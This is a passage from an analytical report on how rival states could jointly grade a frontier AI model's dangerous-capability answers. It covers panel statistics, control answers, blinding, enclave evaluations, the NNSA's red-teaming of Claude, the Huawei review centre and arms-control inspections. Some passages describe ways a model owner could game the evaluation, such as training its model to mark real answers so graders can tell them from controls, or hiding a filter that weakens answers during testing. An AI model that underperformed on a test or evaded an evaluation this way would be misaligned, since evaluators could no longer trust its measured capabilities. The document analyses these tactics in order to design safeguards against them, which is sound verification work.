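| A's graders 4, B's 8, neutral 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |

Trimming barely helps in the first row, because it removes one of A's three low marks and leaves the other two. It suits a panel with one biased judge, not a bloc of three. If the graders marked all 200 answers as in the first row, the median would put A's model at the danger threshold, while the mean would put it well below.

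The median gives the neutral grader a lot of power. When the two blocs split, with three marks on each side, any neutral mark between them is the fourth of the seven and therefore the median. If A's graders give 4 and B's give 6, moving the neutral's mark from 4 to 6 raises the median by 2 points but the mean by only 0.29. The neutral cannot move the median outside that range, so a neutral mark of 9 still leaves the median at 6.

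The further apart the blocs are, the more the neutral grader can influence the result. Suppose the blocs split on every answer and the neutral grader scores each one a quarter of a point too high. Under the median rule, a model that deserves 5.8 gets 6.05 and crosses the threshold. Under the mean, the same error adds less than 0.04 points. The median protects the result from the two states' graders by making it depend on one person, who becomes the obvious target for pressure or a bribe.

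Giving more weight to hand-picked judges doesn't guarantee better marks. Some gymnastics panels included reference judges, chosen by the sport's federation, whose marks counted for more when they differed strongly from those of the other judges. Heiniger and Mercier found that reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary judges and recommended ending their extra power. In one final, a reference judge's bias raised a compatriot's score by 0.267 points. The gymnast still came last, but the same bonus would usually have moved a gymnast up several places.

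The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports Zitzewitz's view that a "strong but disinterested" leader could have restrained the skating judges. Such a neutral leader could question a biased mark without having the sole deciding vote. Three neutrals would be safer still, though the states may struggle to find even one. If all three gave marks between those of the two blocs, the median of the nine marks would be the middle neutral's, so one unreliable neutral could do less damage.

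Under the median rule, graders who want the final mark to be as close as possible to what they think the answer deserves cannot gain by marking dishonestly. Krumer and colleagues trace this advantage to a 1980 result by the economist Moulin. But A's graders may want the lowest mark possible. If all three gave 0, the median would be the lowest of the other four marks. When honest marks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of four averages about 1.5 points below the true value. An answer worth 6 would get roughly 4.5 under the median rule and 3.4 under the mean.

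Marks of 0 would be easy to spot and would trigger a discussion, so a careful bloc would choose a smaller bias. The states could guard against the weaknesses of both rules by calculating both averages and accepting the result only when both fall on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, the reported result would be "inconclusive". Inconclusive results might be common, though, and A could prefer one to a finding that its model is dangerous.

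### Control answers

With three graders on each side and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 answers would be enough to detect a gap of about a quarter of a point between A's graders and B's. But the gap wouldn't show which side was biased. To find that out, the states need to agree on the quality of some control answers in advance and hide them among the real ones. Laboratories that test for chemical weapons receive control samples for the same reason. In a related check in gymnastics, technical committees review videos after a competition and set a "control score" for each routine they examine.

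The number of controls depends on how much a grader's marks vary and how small a bias the states want to catch:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / bias)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real bias. If a grader's marks vary by 1.5 points and the bias is one point, the formula gives 2.8² × 1.5² = 17.6, so the test needs 18 controls. These would add 126 marks to the panel's 1,400. The states would flag any grader whose marks on the controls averaged more than about 0.7 points too high or too low.

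Detecting smaller biases takes many more controls. A half-point bias takes 71, and a quarter-point bias takes 283, more than the number of real answers. Testing the three graders from one state together takes fewer controls because their random errors partly cancel. If they share a half-point bias, 24 controls are enough.

The calculation assumes that the agreed marks are correct, that errors on different answers are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and that the states already know how much the marks vary. If the true variation is 2 points, they need 32 controls instead of 18. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each grader, there is a 30% chance of flagging at least one of seven honest graders. Lowering that chance to about 5% takes 29 controls instead of 18. A flag should therefore lead to a review of the grader's written reasons before anyone removes their marks.

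The most serious assumption is that graders treat the controls like the real answers. A grader who recognises all the controls can mark them honestly and bias everything else. If graders recognised half of them, the controls would show only half of a one-point bias, and the chance of catching it with 18 controls would fall from about 80% to 29%. State A could help its graders spot the controls by training its model to begin every real answer with a particular phrase. The people who agreed on the controls could also describe them to the graders, so they should have no contact with the panel until marking ends.

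Controls made from the tested model's own answers would be harder to recognise. Before marking starts, a neutral expert who won't be a grader could change one salt concentration in some of the model's answers so that the protocol fails. The style would stay the same, and the agreed cap would limit the mark to 3. But a control that deserves 1 can't expose a grader who wants to take off 2 points. The states would need good and middling controls to catch A's graders marking too low, and poor and middling ones to catch B's marking too high.

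### Hiding which model wrote the answers

Graders would find it harder to act on bias if they didn't know whose model they were marking, but removing the model's name doesn't hide this when only one model takes the test. Even if control answers are mixed in, most of the answers will come from A's model, so a grader from A can still lower its score by marking everything low.

The states could make it hard for graders to know whose model wrote an answer by giving the same 200 questions to both A's and B's models and mixing the answers. A's graders would then risk marking down their rival's model, which might help B. The drawbacks are large, since the panel would have to give 2,800 marks instead of 1,400 and B would have to show its own model's answers to A's experts. B's model would also need to be about as capable as A's, or graders could tell from an answer's quality which model wrote it.

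Style could also reveal which model wrote an answer. Software could rewrite all the answers in the same style, but a small change in wording might make a working protocol fail. The states could instead test whether the blinding had worked by asking each grader, after the marks were locked, to guess the source of 100 answers drawn equally from the two models. Someone guessing at random would usually get between 40 and 60 right. A grader who got 80 right could tell the models apart, although a dishonest grader could hide this ability by getting some wrong on purpose.

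## Working examples of cleared experts reviewing AI models and foreign code

Experts have already reviewed guarded AI models and foreign code under rules that are partly public. A nonprofit graded the answers of a Google model that had run in an enclave, and US nuclear weapons specialists tested Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret environment. In Banbury, England, staff with British security clearances have examined source code from the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei. The cases differ in who saw the secrets, what information left the secure environment and how much the two sides distrusted each other.

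### A Google model and unseen questions

In November, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reported the first test that kept both a company's proprietary model and another organisation's questions secret. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. The questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that tests how models respond to requests for harmful help, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm. No model had processed these prompts before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, handled them during the test.

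The weights and the prompts went over encrypted connections into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The enclave certifies its software with a signed hash and, as in the earlier GPT-2 trial, runs only code that both sides have approved. In Trask and colleagues' design, a side may hide code that contains trade secrets, as long as a program confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The test owner can be confident that this code isn't copying the test questions, without learning how the model works.

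The paper's diagram shows only aggregate metrics leaving the enclave, which would mean that software scored the answers inside it. In the test, however, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. Trask and colleagues don't explain the difference or report the grades, the number of prompts or the number of graders. The test is therefore good evidence that people can grade answers from an enclave, but not of how well they do it.

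AVERI's staff saw both the questions and the answers, so in effect the test owner's side supplied the graders. Google risked little by allowing this, because anyone can buy answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the paper mentions no penalty for a bad result. A's model, by contrast, might be one that nobody outside A has used, in which case even its ordinary answers would be secret. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also ran the Google model on its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. This let a government body test a foreign company's model, though the company was a willing partner.

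Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in the protection. Gemini relies on some proprietary software that the engineers could not replace with open-source parts without a much larger project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine it to the agreed list. AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the process uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and checked the certificate showing what the enclave was running.

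Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave keeps data private unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. But here the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model, so AVERI was relying on the company it was hiding the prompts from. AVERI could reasonably expect Google not to risk its reputation over a benchmark. B would not have that confidence in a cloud that A ran, so the two states have good reason to use a neutral data center.

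The test also ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters of chips as their next step.

The enclave added less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck was the human coordination needed for legal agreements and code review. They want to bring that effort close to zero, so that trusting an enclave becomes as routine as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Human grading would add to the effort, because a cleared panel would need vetting, travel and secure accommodation.

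### Nuclear secrets and criteria that can leave the room

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude in April 2024. Its experts red-teamed the model, trying to make it produce dangerous information. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment. The company did not disclose what the experts found.

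A private company would struggle to do this work alone, because a grader judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon has to know which details matter, and many of those details are secret. The NNSA's experts already had the knowledge and the clearances, and they worked in a secure environment where they could compare Claude's answers with what they knew.

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that, according to Anthropic, help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team, which used it to build a classifier.

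The two sides then had to check the classifier without exposing nuclear secrets or users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

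Those three figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. On real traffic, where harmless conversations are far more common, a 2% error rate would produce many false alarms. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step that summarised several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless.

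A and B could divide the work in a similar way. B's experts would study the dangerous protocols in private and write a rubric that A's experts could read, but B would keep the reference answers secret. A would then have to accept B's criteria without knowing the reasons for them. Anthropic could accept the NNSA's criteria this way because both wanted a classifier that catches people seeking help with weapons. A, however, would suspect that B had chosen its criteria to make A's model look dangerous.

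Checking labels would also be riskier between rivals, because every correction shows more precisely what the experts consider dangerous. Suppose A submits ten versions of a protocol that differ only in one temperature, and B's experts label the four hottest as dangerous. A now knows roughly what temperature the process needs, even though B never showed it a secret document. B could reduce this risk by writing the sample protocols itself and limiting how many labels it gives.

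Outsiders can check very little of the NNSA's work. The percentages measure how often the classifier agreed with the labels, not whether the labels were right. To test the labels, outsiders would need the prompts, the list of indicators and enough secret knowledge to notice what the list leaves out. They would also need the red-teaming results to know whether Claude had revealed anything dangerous.

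### The withheld American testing framework

The US government has since planned a broader form of secret testing. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires protections for developers' secrets, including against insiders. It does not authorise a compulsory licence.

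The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was unclassified but not public, and its benchmarks and thresholds were classified (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

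The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), one was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, which covers classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the August description of the framework as unclassified.

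The public therefore cannot tell whether people or software grade the models' answers, or what the grades mean. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These assessors could be independent of an American developer, but China would probably regard them as part of the US government.

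Secrecy may also be spreading to tests whose results the government used to publish. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments matters more for mutual testing. Nobody outside knew in October, when the framework was still unpublished and Conner (2026) raised the question in *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, an American developer that had joined the framework might be unable to take a rival state's test, even in a neutral enclave.

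### British readers of Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) involved much more distrust. The British government wanted to limit the risks of using Huawei equipment in Britain's telephone and internet networks, so it agreed with Huawei to set up a centre in Banbury to examine the company's products. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* says the centre opened in November 2010, met the government's standards for a secure facility and belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid the staff, but the British government decided whether to give them security clearance.

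The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* gives the fullest recent account of the centre. At the end of 2020, the centre had 39 of its 40 budgeted staff. All of them needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services must hold. Vetting typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort while they waited. Staff could do the core work only inside the secure building, so the pandemic cut the time they could spend on it. The centre still produced 30 reports in 2020, 24 of them on individual products.

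The reports gave British officials and network operators a detailed view of Huawei's software, and Huawei received a list of flaws to fix. Huawei therefore had to accept that the British government might know about a flaw before the company had fixed it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which directed the work, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ could have used such a flaw to collect intelligence in other countries where Huawei sold the same equipment, although the board's report gives no sign that this happened.

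The government created the oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was the deputy chair. Government departments and telecoms operators also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in disputes.

All the members, including Huawei's, agreed to the 2021 report, which found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security during 2020. This is encouraging for a joint panel, because the inspected side's representatives accepted an unfavourable result. But they knew that GCHQ could overrule them, and a refusal might have damaged Huawei's business in Britain, pressures that A's graders would not face.

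### Auditing the reviewers' independence

The reviewers worked for a company owned by Huawei, whose products they were reviewing. The oversight board commissioned a yearly audit from the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not influencing the reviewers. The British government paid for the audit, and the auditors held the same clearance as the reviewers. The auditors looked at the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and at whether Huawei supplied what the reviewers asked for. They did not assess the quality of the technical work or who could enter the building.

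The audit for 2020 found that the arrangements worked, with four exceptions. In one, a letter from Huawei that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff expired on 20 December, and its replacement came late. In another, the hardware for six of the centre's nine requests that year arrived after the agreed deadline. Auditors had reported similar delays in previous years. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that neither problem had affected the centre's effectiveness.

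Even so, an uncooperative model owner could easily obstruct a test by delivering its model late. A could keep promising to deliver next month while it trained a safer-looking version. A and B would need a delivery date and a consequence for missing it, such as a public finding that the test failed because of A.

The board was more worried about how products were chosen. It insisted that the NCSC must be free to decide what the centre examined, but a contractual matter in 2020 had limited that freedom in practice. The equivalent for AI tests would be a dispute over which of A's models B may test.

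### What the reviewers found

The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident over time. It concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". By its 2020 report, it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Commsrisk's *UK Spooks Found Huawei Network Flaw with ‘National Significance’* reports that the reviewers had also found a flaw of "national significance" that forced British operators to take extraordinary action.

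It is hard to tell from these judgements whether Huawei's products got worse or the reviewers got better at finding faults. The reviewers wrote their assessments in prose, and the board's reports don't describe any equivalent of control answers, which could have shown how many known faults the reviewers caught. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that finding problems showed the system was working properly. That is a fair point about the reviewers' independence, since they criticised the company that paid them, but finding many careless mistakes doesn't show that they would have found a flaw hidden on purpose.

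Faults also proved harder to fix than to find. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. But in 2018 the board and the operators had demanded a way to replace an outdated operating system in Huawei's equipment, and about a quarter of the affected circuit boards still had the old system at the start of 2021.

### Whether the reviewed code was the deployed code

The reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, but network equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that another program produces from that text. Even a careful review of the source is of little use if the network's binary was built from different code. The centre therefore needed to build a binary from the source code it held and show that this binary was equivalent to the one in the network.

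This is difficult because the same source can produce different binaries. The build process may insert the date or use a slightly different version of a tool, so the binaries can differ even if nobody has tampered with the code. The centre at first could not reproduce Huawei's builds because code changed during and after development, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. It then worked with Huawei's engineers and achieved a repeatable build for one of four selected products.

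In 2020, Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds. It promised that from December that year, official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain would also meet the standard. So for most of the centre's first ten years, its reviewers could not routinely prove they were reading the code that British networks ran.

Checking an AI model's weights avoids part of this difficulty, because the hash comparison that Scher and Thiergart propose requires no rebuilding. The software around the model is more like Huawei's code. A filter or hidden instruction in that software could make the same weights give weaker answers in the test, and the graders would see only the answers.

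### How outside politics limited the centre

The centre's role narrowed mainly because of American sanctions, not because of a dispute in Banbury. The United States put Huawei's British business, including HCSEC, on a trade blacklist in May 2019 and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions made the centre less productive. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company that was not on the list, a move the HCSEC Oversight Board called the only way to keep it running. The NCSC had already advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, partly because it feared the American rules would stop it from giving enough assurance about them.

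A neutral grading site could be just as vulnerable if it depended on chips, software or staff from a country that later imposed sanctions. Before a test, A and B should therefore agree on who can replace each supplier.

The British government has not published the board's annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. The centre has continued its work, but it is unclear whether the board still produces the report. The public has lost its main way to judge the reviewers' findings, though Britain still has access to them. If A or B could block the release of an unfavourable result, it would have less reason to take the test honestly, so both states should receive the result automatically.

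### What carries over to rivals

Google and AVERI were partners, as were Anthropic and the NNSA. Each side wanted the work to succeed, and neither company was giving its secrets to a rival state. A and B could adapt techniques from these cases, such as mutual approval of code and criteria written for release. But the cases don't show that A would trust B's experts with an unreleased model's answers.

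The Huawei centre operated amid greater distrust, but Britain examined the Chinese company's code without opening British code to Chinese reviewers. Huawei had a commercial reason to accept this because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. A government that tests a rival's AI model usually cannot offer market access in return, and may already restrict the model's sale.

A and B would probably have to trade access instead, with each state letting the other's experts read its model's answers. The bargain is fragile if one model is much stronger, because the state with the stronger model reveals more than it learns. The order of the tests also matters, because if A goes first and does badly, B already knows what A's model can do and could refuse to take its turn. The states could avoid this by running both models before either side reads an answer, then giving both sets of answers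 to the graders at the same time.

None of the three cases tested a panel on which experts from both sides mark the same answers. AVERI's staff graded for the evaluator, the NNSA's experts served one government, and Britain cleared everyone who reviewed Huawei's code. The centre in Banbury is still a useful model for protecting graders from whoever pays them. A and B could give a neutral panel its full budget before the test and let cleared auditors check each year whether either state had withheld material or interfered with appointments. Banbury's British auditors only had to satisfy the British government, but these auditors would have to satisfy both states, so they would have to come from outside both, or each state would need its own team.

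## Inspection practice between rival states and its failures

Inspectors from rival states have worked inside each other's secret sites since the late 1980s. Their rules cover four issues that a grading panel would also face: who may inspect, what the host may hide, who may learn dangerous information, and how to protect the findings from misuse. These rules have been tested in real cases, some of which went badly.

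In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped verify the ban, but they would also have created opportunities to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to describe a cycle that AI agreements could fall into. A state that fears spying restricts access, which raises more doubt about its compliance, so the other state demands more access.

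### Choosing the people

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each state gave the other a list of up to 200 proposed inspectors for short visits, and a second list of up to 200 who would live beside a missile factory and check what left it. All inspectors had to be citizens of the state that sent them. The host had 20 days to respond and could reject anyone on the factory list. For short visits, the treaty required the host to confirm its agreement and gave no procedure for refusing a newly proposed inspector.

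Either state could also have an inspector removed later. If the host decided that the inspector had broken the inspection rules, or had ever committed a crime on its territory, the other state had to strike the name immediately.

Objections did little damage because the lists were long. Most visiting teams had no more than ten members, so a full list held 20 names for every place. In the procedure for the 200 answers, each state nominates only six graders for three seats, so three objections would leave no spares. A and B could copy the INF rule only in fields with plenty of qualified people.

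INF inspectors had the same immunity from prosecution as diplomats, and after they went home they kept it for anything they had done as part of the job. B's experts would probably refuse to enter a grading room in A without similar protection. But the treaty also barred the host from reading inspectors' papers, and a grading room could not offer that protection because graders have to leave their notes behind. If graders had immunity, A's main sanction against a dishonest one would be to send them home.

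The treaty forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned unless the state that sent them allowed it. American inspectors could therefore tell Washington everything they learned. Inspectors could also phone their embassy at any time, on lines the host provided. These rules make sense if the drafters expected both governments to question their own inspectors afterwards. The host protected its secrets by controlling what the inspectors saw.

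It also controlled what the inspectors brought. Escorts examined the equipment on arrival, with the inspectors watching, and impounded anything the inspection did not require. Between visits, the equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers in a store that opened only when both states were present. On most visits, the inspectors had to ask an escort to take any photographs, using the inspecting state's instant camera, and each side kept a print.

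New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, kept the system of agreed lists, objections and immunities. It allowed each state up to 18 inspections a year.

Inspectors who serve an international body raise a different problem, because they are not supposed to report to any one government. The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for UNSCOM's successor.

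In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence about Iraq from UNSCOM's inspectors but called it a by-product of their mission, as Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. Washington confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services. This interception was arguably within UNSCOM's remit, because those services were helping to hide the weapons that UNSCOM was looking for. Richard Butler, who led the commission, said that it had "absolutely not" helped anyone to spy, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

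A more serious allegation followed in March, as Springer recounts in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The Washington Post, citing unnamed US officials, reported that the technicians had also hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly did not know, and the messages had nothing to do with its search for banned weapons. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly. A White House spokesman did say that everything the United States had done was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

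The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, before the reports appeared in January and February 1999, but the reports made it harder to send UNSCOM back. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, wrote at the time that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition.

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, hired most of its staff as UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Under the UN plan, outside specialists would first go through UNMOVIC's own training and then work under UN contracts, and any expert supplied free of charge by a government needed the chairman's approval. The plan also limited some information, such as the timing and targets of inspections, to staff who needed it.

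A neutral grading panel should pay its graders from a common fund, because a grader who stays on a government's payroll looks like that government's agent. Changing who pays the staff would not have revealed an antenna inside a camera relay, however. The INF rule on examining equipment addresses that risk more directly. A and B should both inspect the screens, note-taking computers and offline library in the grading room. The technicians who maintain this equipment need as much vetting as the graders.

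A grader's hidden tie to one state also damages a neutral panel more than a joint one. Moscow knew that American INF inspectors worked for Washington and prepared for their visits accordingly. If a supposedly neutral grader turns out to work for state B, state A can dispute every mark the panel has given, including the accurate ones.

Even well-chosen inspectors cannot work when relations between their governments collapse. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Russia notified the United States on 28 February 2023 that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges, as Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports. Putin said that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine,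 a reason unrelated to the inspectors' conduct. That June, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, according to the case study in *Governing dual-use technologies* by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024).

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals and no inspections, RFE/RL reported. Russia had offered to respect the main limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The United States and China have never inspected each other's nuclear forces under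 a treaty, so they would have less shared practice to build on than the United States and Russia.

A crisis is less likely to interrupt a two-month test than a ten-year treaty, but A and B should still decide in advance what happens if one of them recalls its graders. Suppose A's three graders leave after 120 answers. If that voids the whole test, A can escape any result that seems to be going badly. The states could instead accept the marks already locked. With a typical error of 2 points per answer, the uncertainty in the average would be 0.18 points, compared with 0.14 for the full test. This works only if the graders see the answers in random order, because otherwise the first 120 might be the easy ones. If each grader has a different order, the rule could be limited to the answers that all seven have marked.

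### Shielding unrelated secrets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Because the site may hold military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the convention provides for managed access, which lets the host shield those secrets while the inspectors look for evidence of a violation.

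The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It can ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover to show that no pipes run into a tank.

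No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little experience of managed access when the host has something to hide. Governments have practised it in exercises. Britain held trial inspections at its own military sites while diplomats were still negotiating the convention, and these helped develop the method. But an exercise is unlikely to reproduce a real dispute when the inspectors and hosts work for the same government.

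Covers work well when the secret and the evidence are separate objects. An inspector can check a tank for nerve agent without seeing the covered radar set next to it. In a laboratory protocol, the secret and the evidence are often the same detail, so a cover, like redaction, hides both. Managed access could protect what surrounds an answer, such as the reasoning trace and the tool log, much better than the answer itself.

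Random selection would be easier to adopt. A could let the panel pick 50 of the 200 answers at random and keep the rest sealed. This would cut the sensitive reading by three quarters and prevent A from steering the choice towards harmless answers. The sample would give a reasonable estimate of the average, but it could easily miss something rare. If only one of the 200 answers contained a dangerous new method, a random 50 would miss it 75% of the time.

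The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, also hides information with software. Its inspectors analyse samples with a gas chromatograph linked to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the chemicals in a mixture by how quickly they travel through a long, thin tube. The spectrometer then breaks each chemical's molecules into charged fragments, whose masses form a pattern that helps to identify the chemical. The complete set of patterns could reveal a company's recipe for a new drug or pesticide.

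To prevent this, inspectors can run an American program called AMDIS in a "blinded" mode. The program separates overlapping patterns, then compares each one with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention. It displays only the matches, so the host's recipe stays secret unless it includes something in the library.

This method works only if somebody knows what to look for. The convention's lists did not include Novichok nerve agents until 2020, decades after Soviet chemists developed them, so an analysis restricted to listed chemicals could have missed one before then. A and B could similarly build a program that searches the 200 answers for known dangerous steps and reveals nothing else. It would help find the steps that B already fears, but it would probably miss a new route, which may be the most important thing the test could find.

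Some inspection devices hide even more and show only yes or no. Britain and Norway began working on such an information barrier in 2007, to help check whether a state was dismantling its nuclear warheads. Norway has no nuclear weapons and has promised never to acquire them, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn a warhead's design. But the inspectors needed evidence that a closed container held what the host declared.

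The device measures gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit gamma rays of different energies, so a detector can estimate the ratio of the two. The full readings could help a specialist work out details of the warhead, so the device analyses them internally and never displays them. Its lights show only whether the container holds plutonium with a ratio typical of weapons.

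In 2009, the two countries rehearsed dismantling an imaginary warhead in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British officials playing the inspectors, so that nobody had to reveal real warhead secrets. Radioactive cobalt replaced the plutonium. The inspectors used seals and tags to track the containers, and an early version of the information barrier to check what was inside them.

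The exercise showed that a host could protect sensitive details and still give inspectors useful evidence, but it left two hard problems. A positive reading shows that a container holds the declared material but does not show that the material came from a real warhead. Both sides also need to be able to trust the device. The inspectors may worry that the host has rigged it to show the right light, and the host may worry that it secretly records the readings.

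Designing a device jointly and using simple parts makes hidden functions easier to find. The partners can also build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose some at random to take home and dismantle, while the host keeps any device that has measured a warhead. If the host has rigged three of ten devices and the inspectors take five home, the chance of missing all three is about 8% (21/252), assuming dismantling always reveals tampering. The same approach would not work for a judge model, because nobody can yet check its weights the way an engineer traces a simple circuit.

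A yes-or-no device suits plutonium because the question has a physical answer that does not depend on who asks it. The states can agree on a limit for the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 and test the device with samples of known composition. If it shows the right light in all of 100 independent tests, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar samples is below 3%. Weapons-grade plutonium contains roughly 0.06 grams of plutonium-240 per gram of plutonium-239, and plutonium from ordinary power reactors usually contains several times as much. The limit falls in the wide gap between these values, so a small measuring error rarely changes the light.

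Protocols are much harder to fit into this scheme. No instrument measures whether a written plan would succeed, so the device would have to contain either a judge model or people. The model that deserves an average of 5.8 is also so close to the threshold of 6 that a small error changes the result.

Daley proposes that AI inspections should be "filterable", meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it unproven that monitoring AI chips could meet this standard against a hostile state. A grading room could meet part of the standard for files, because A can verify that no device left the room, but not for what the graders remember.

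### Restricting who may learn the subject

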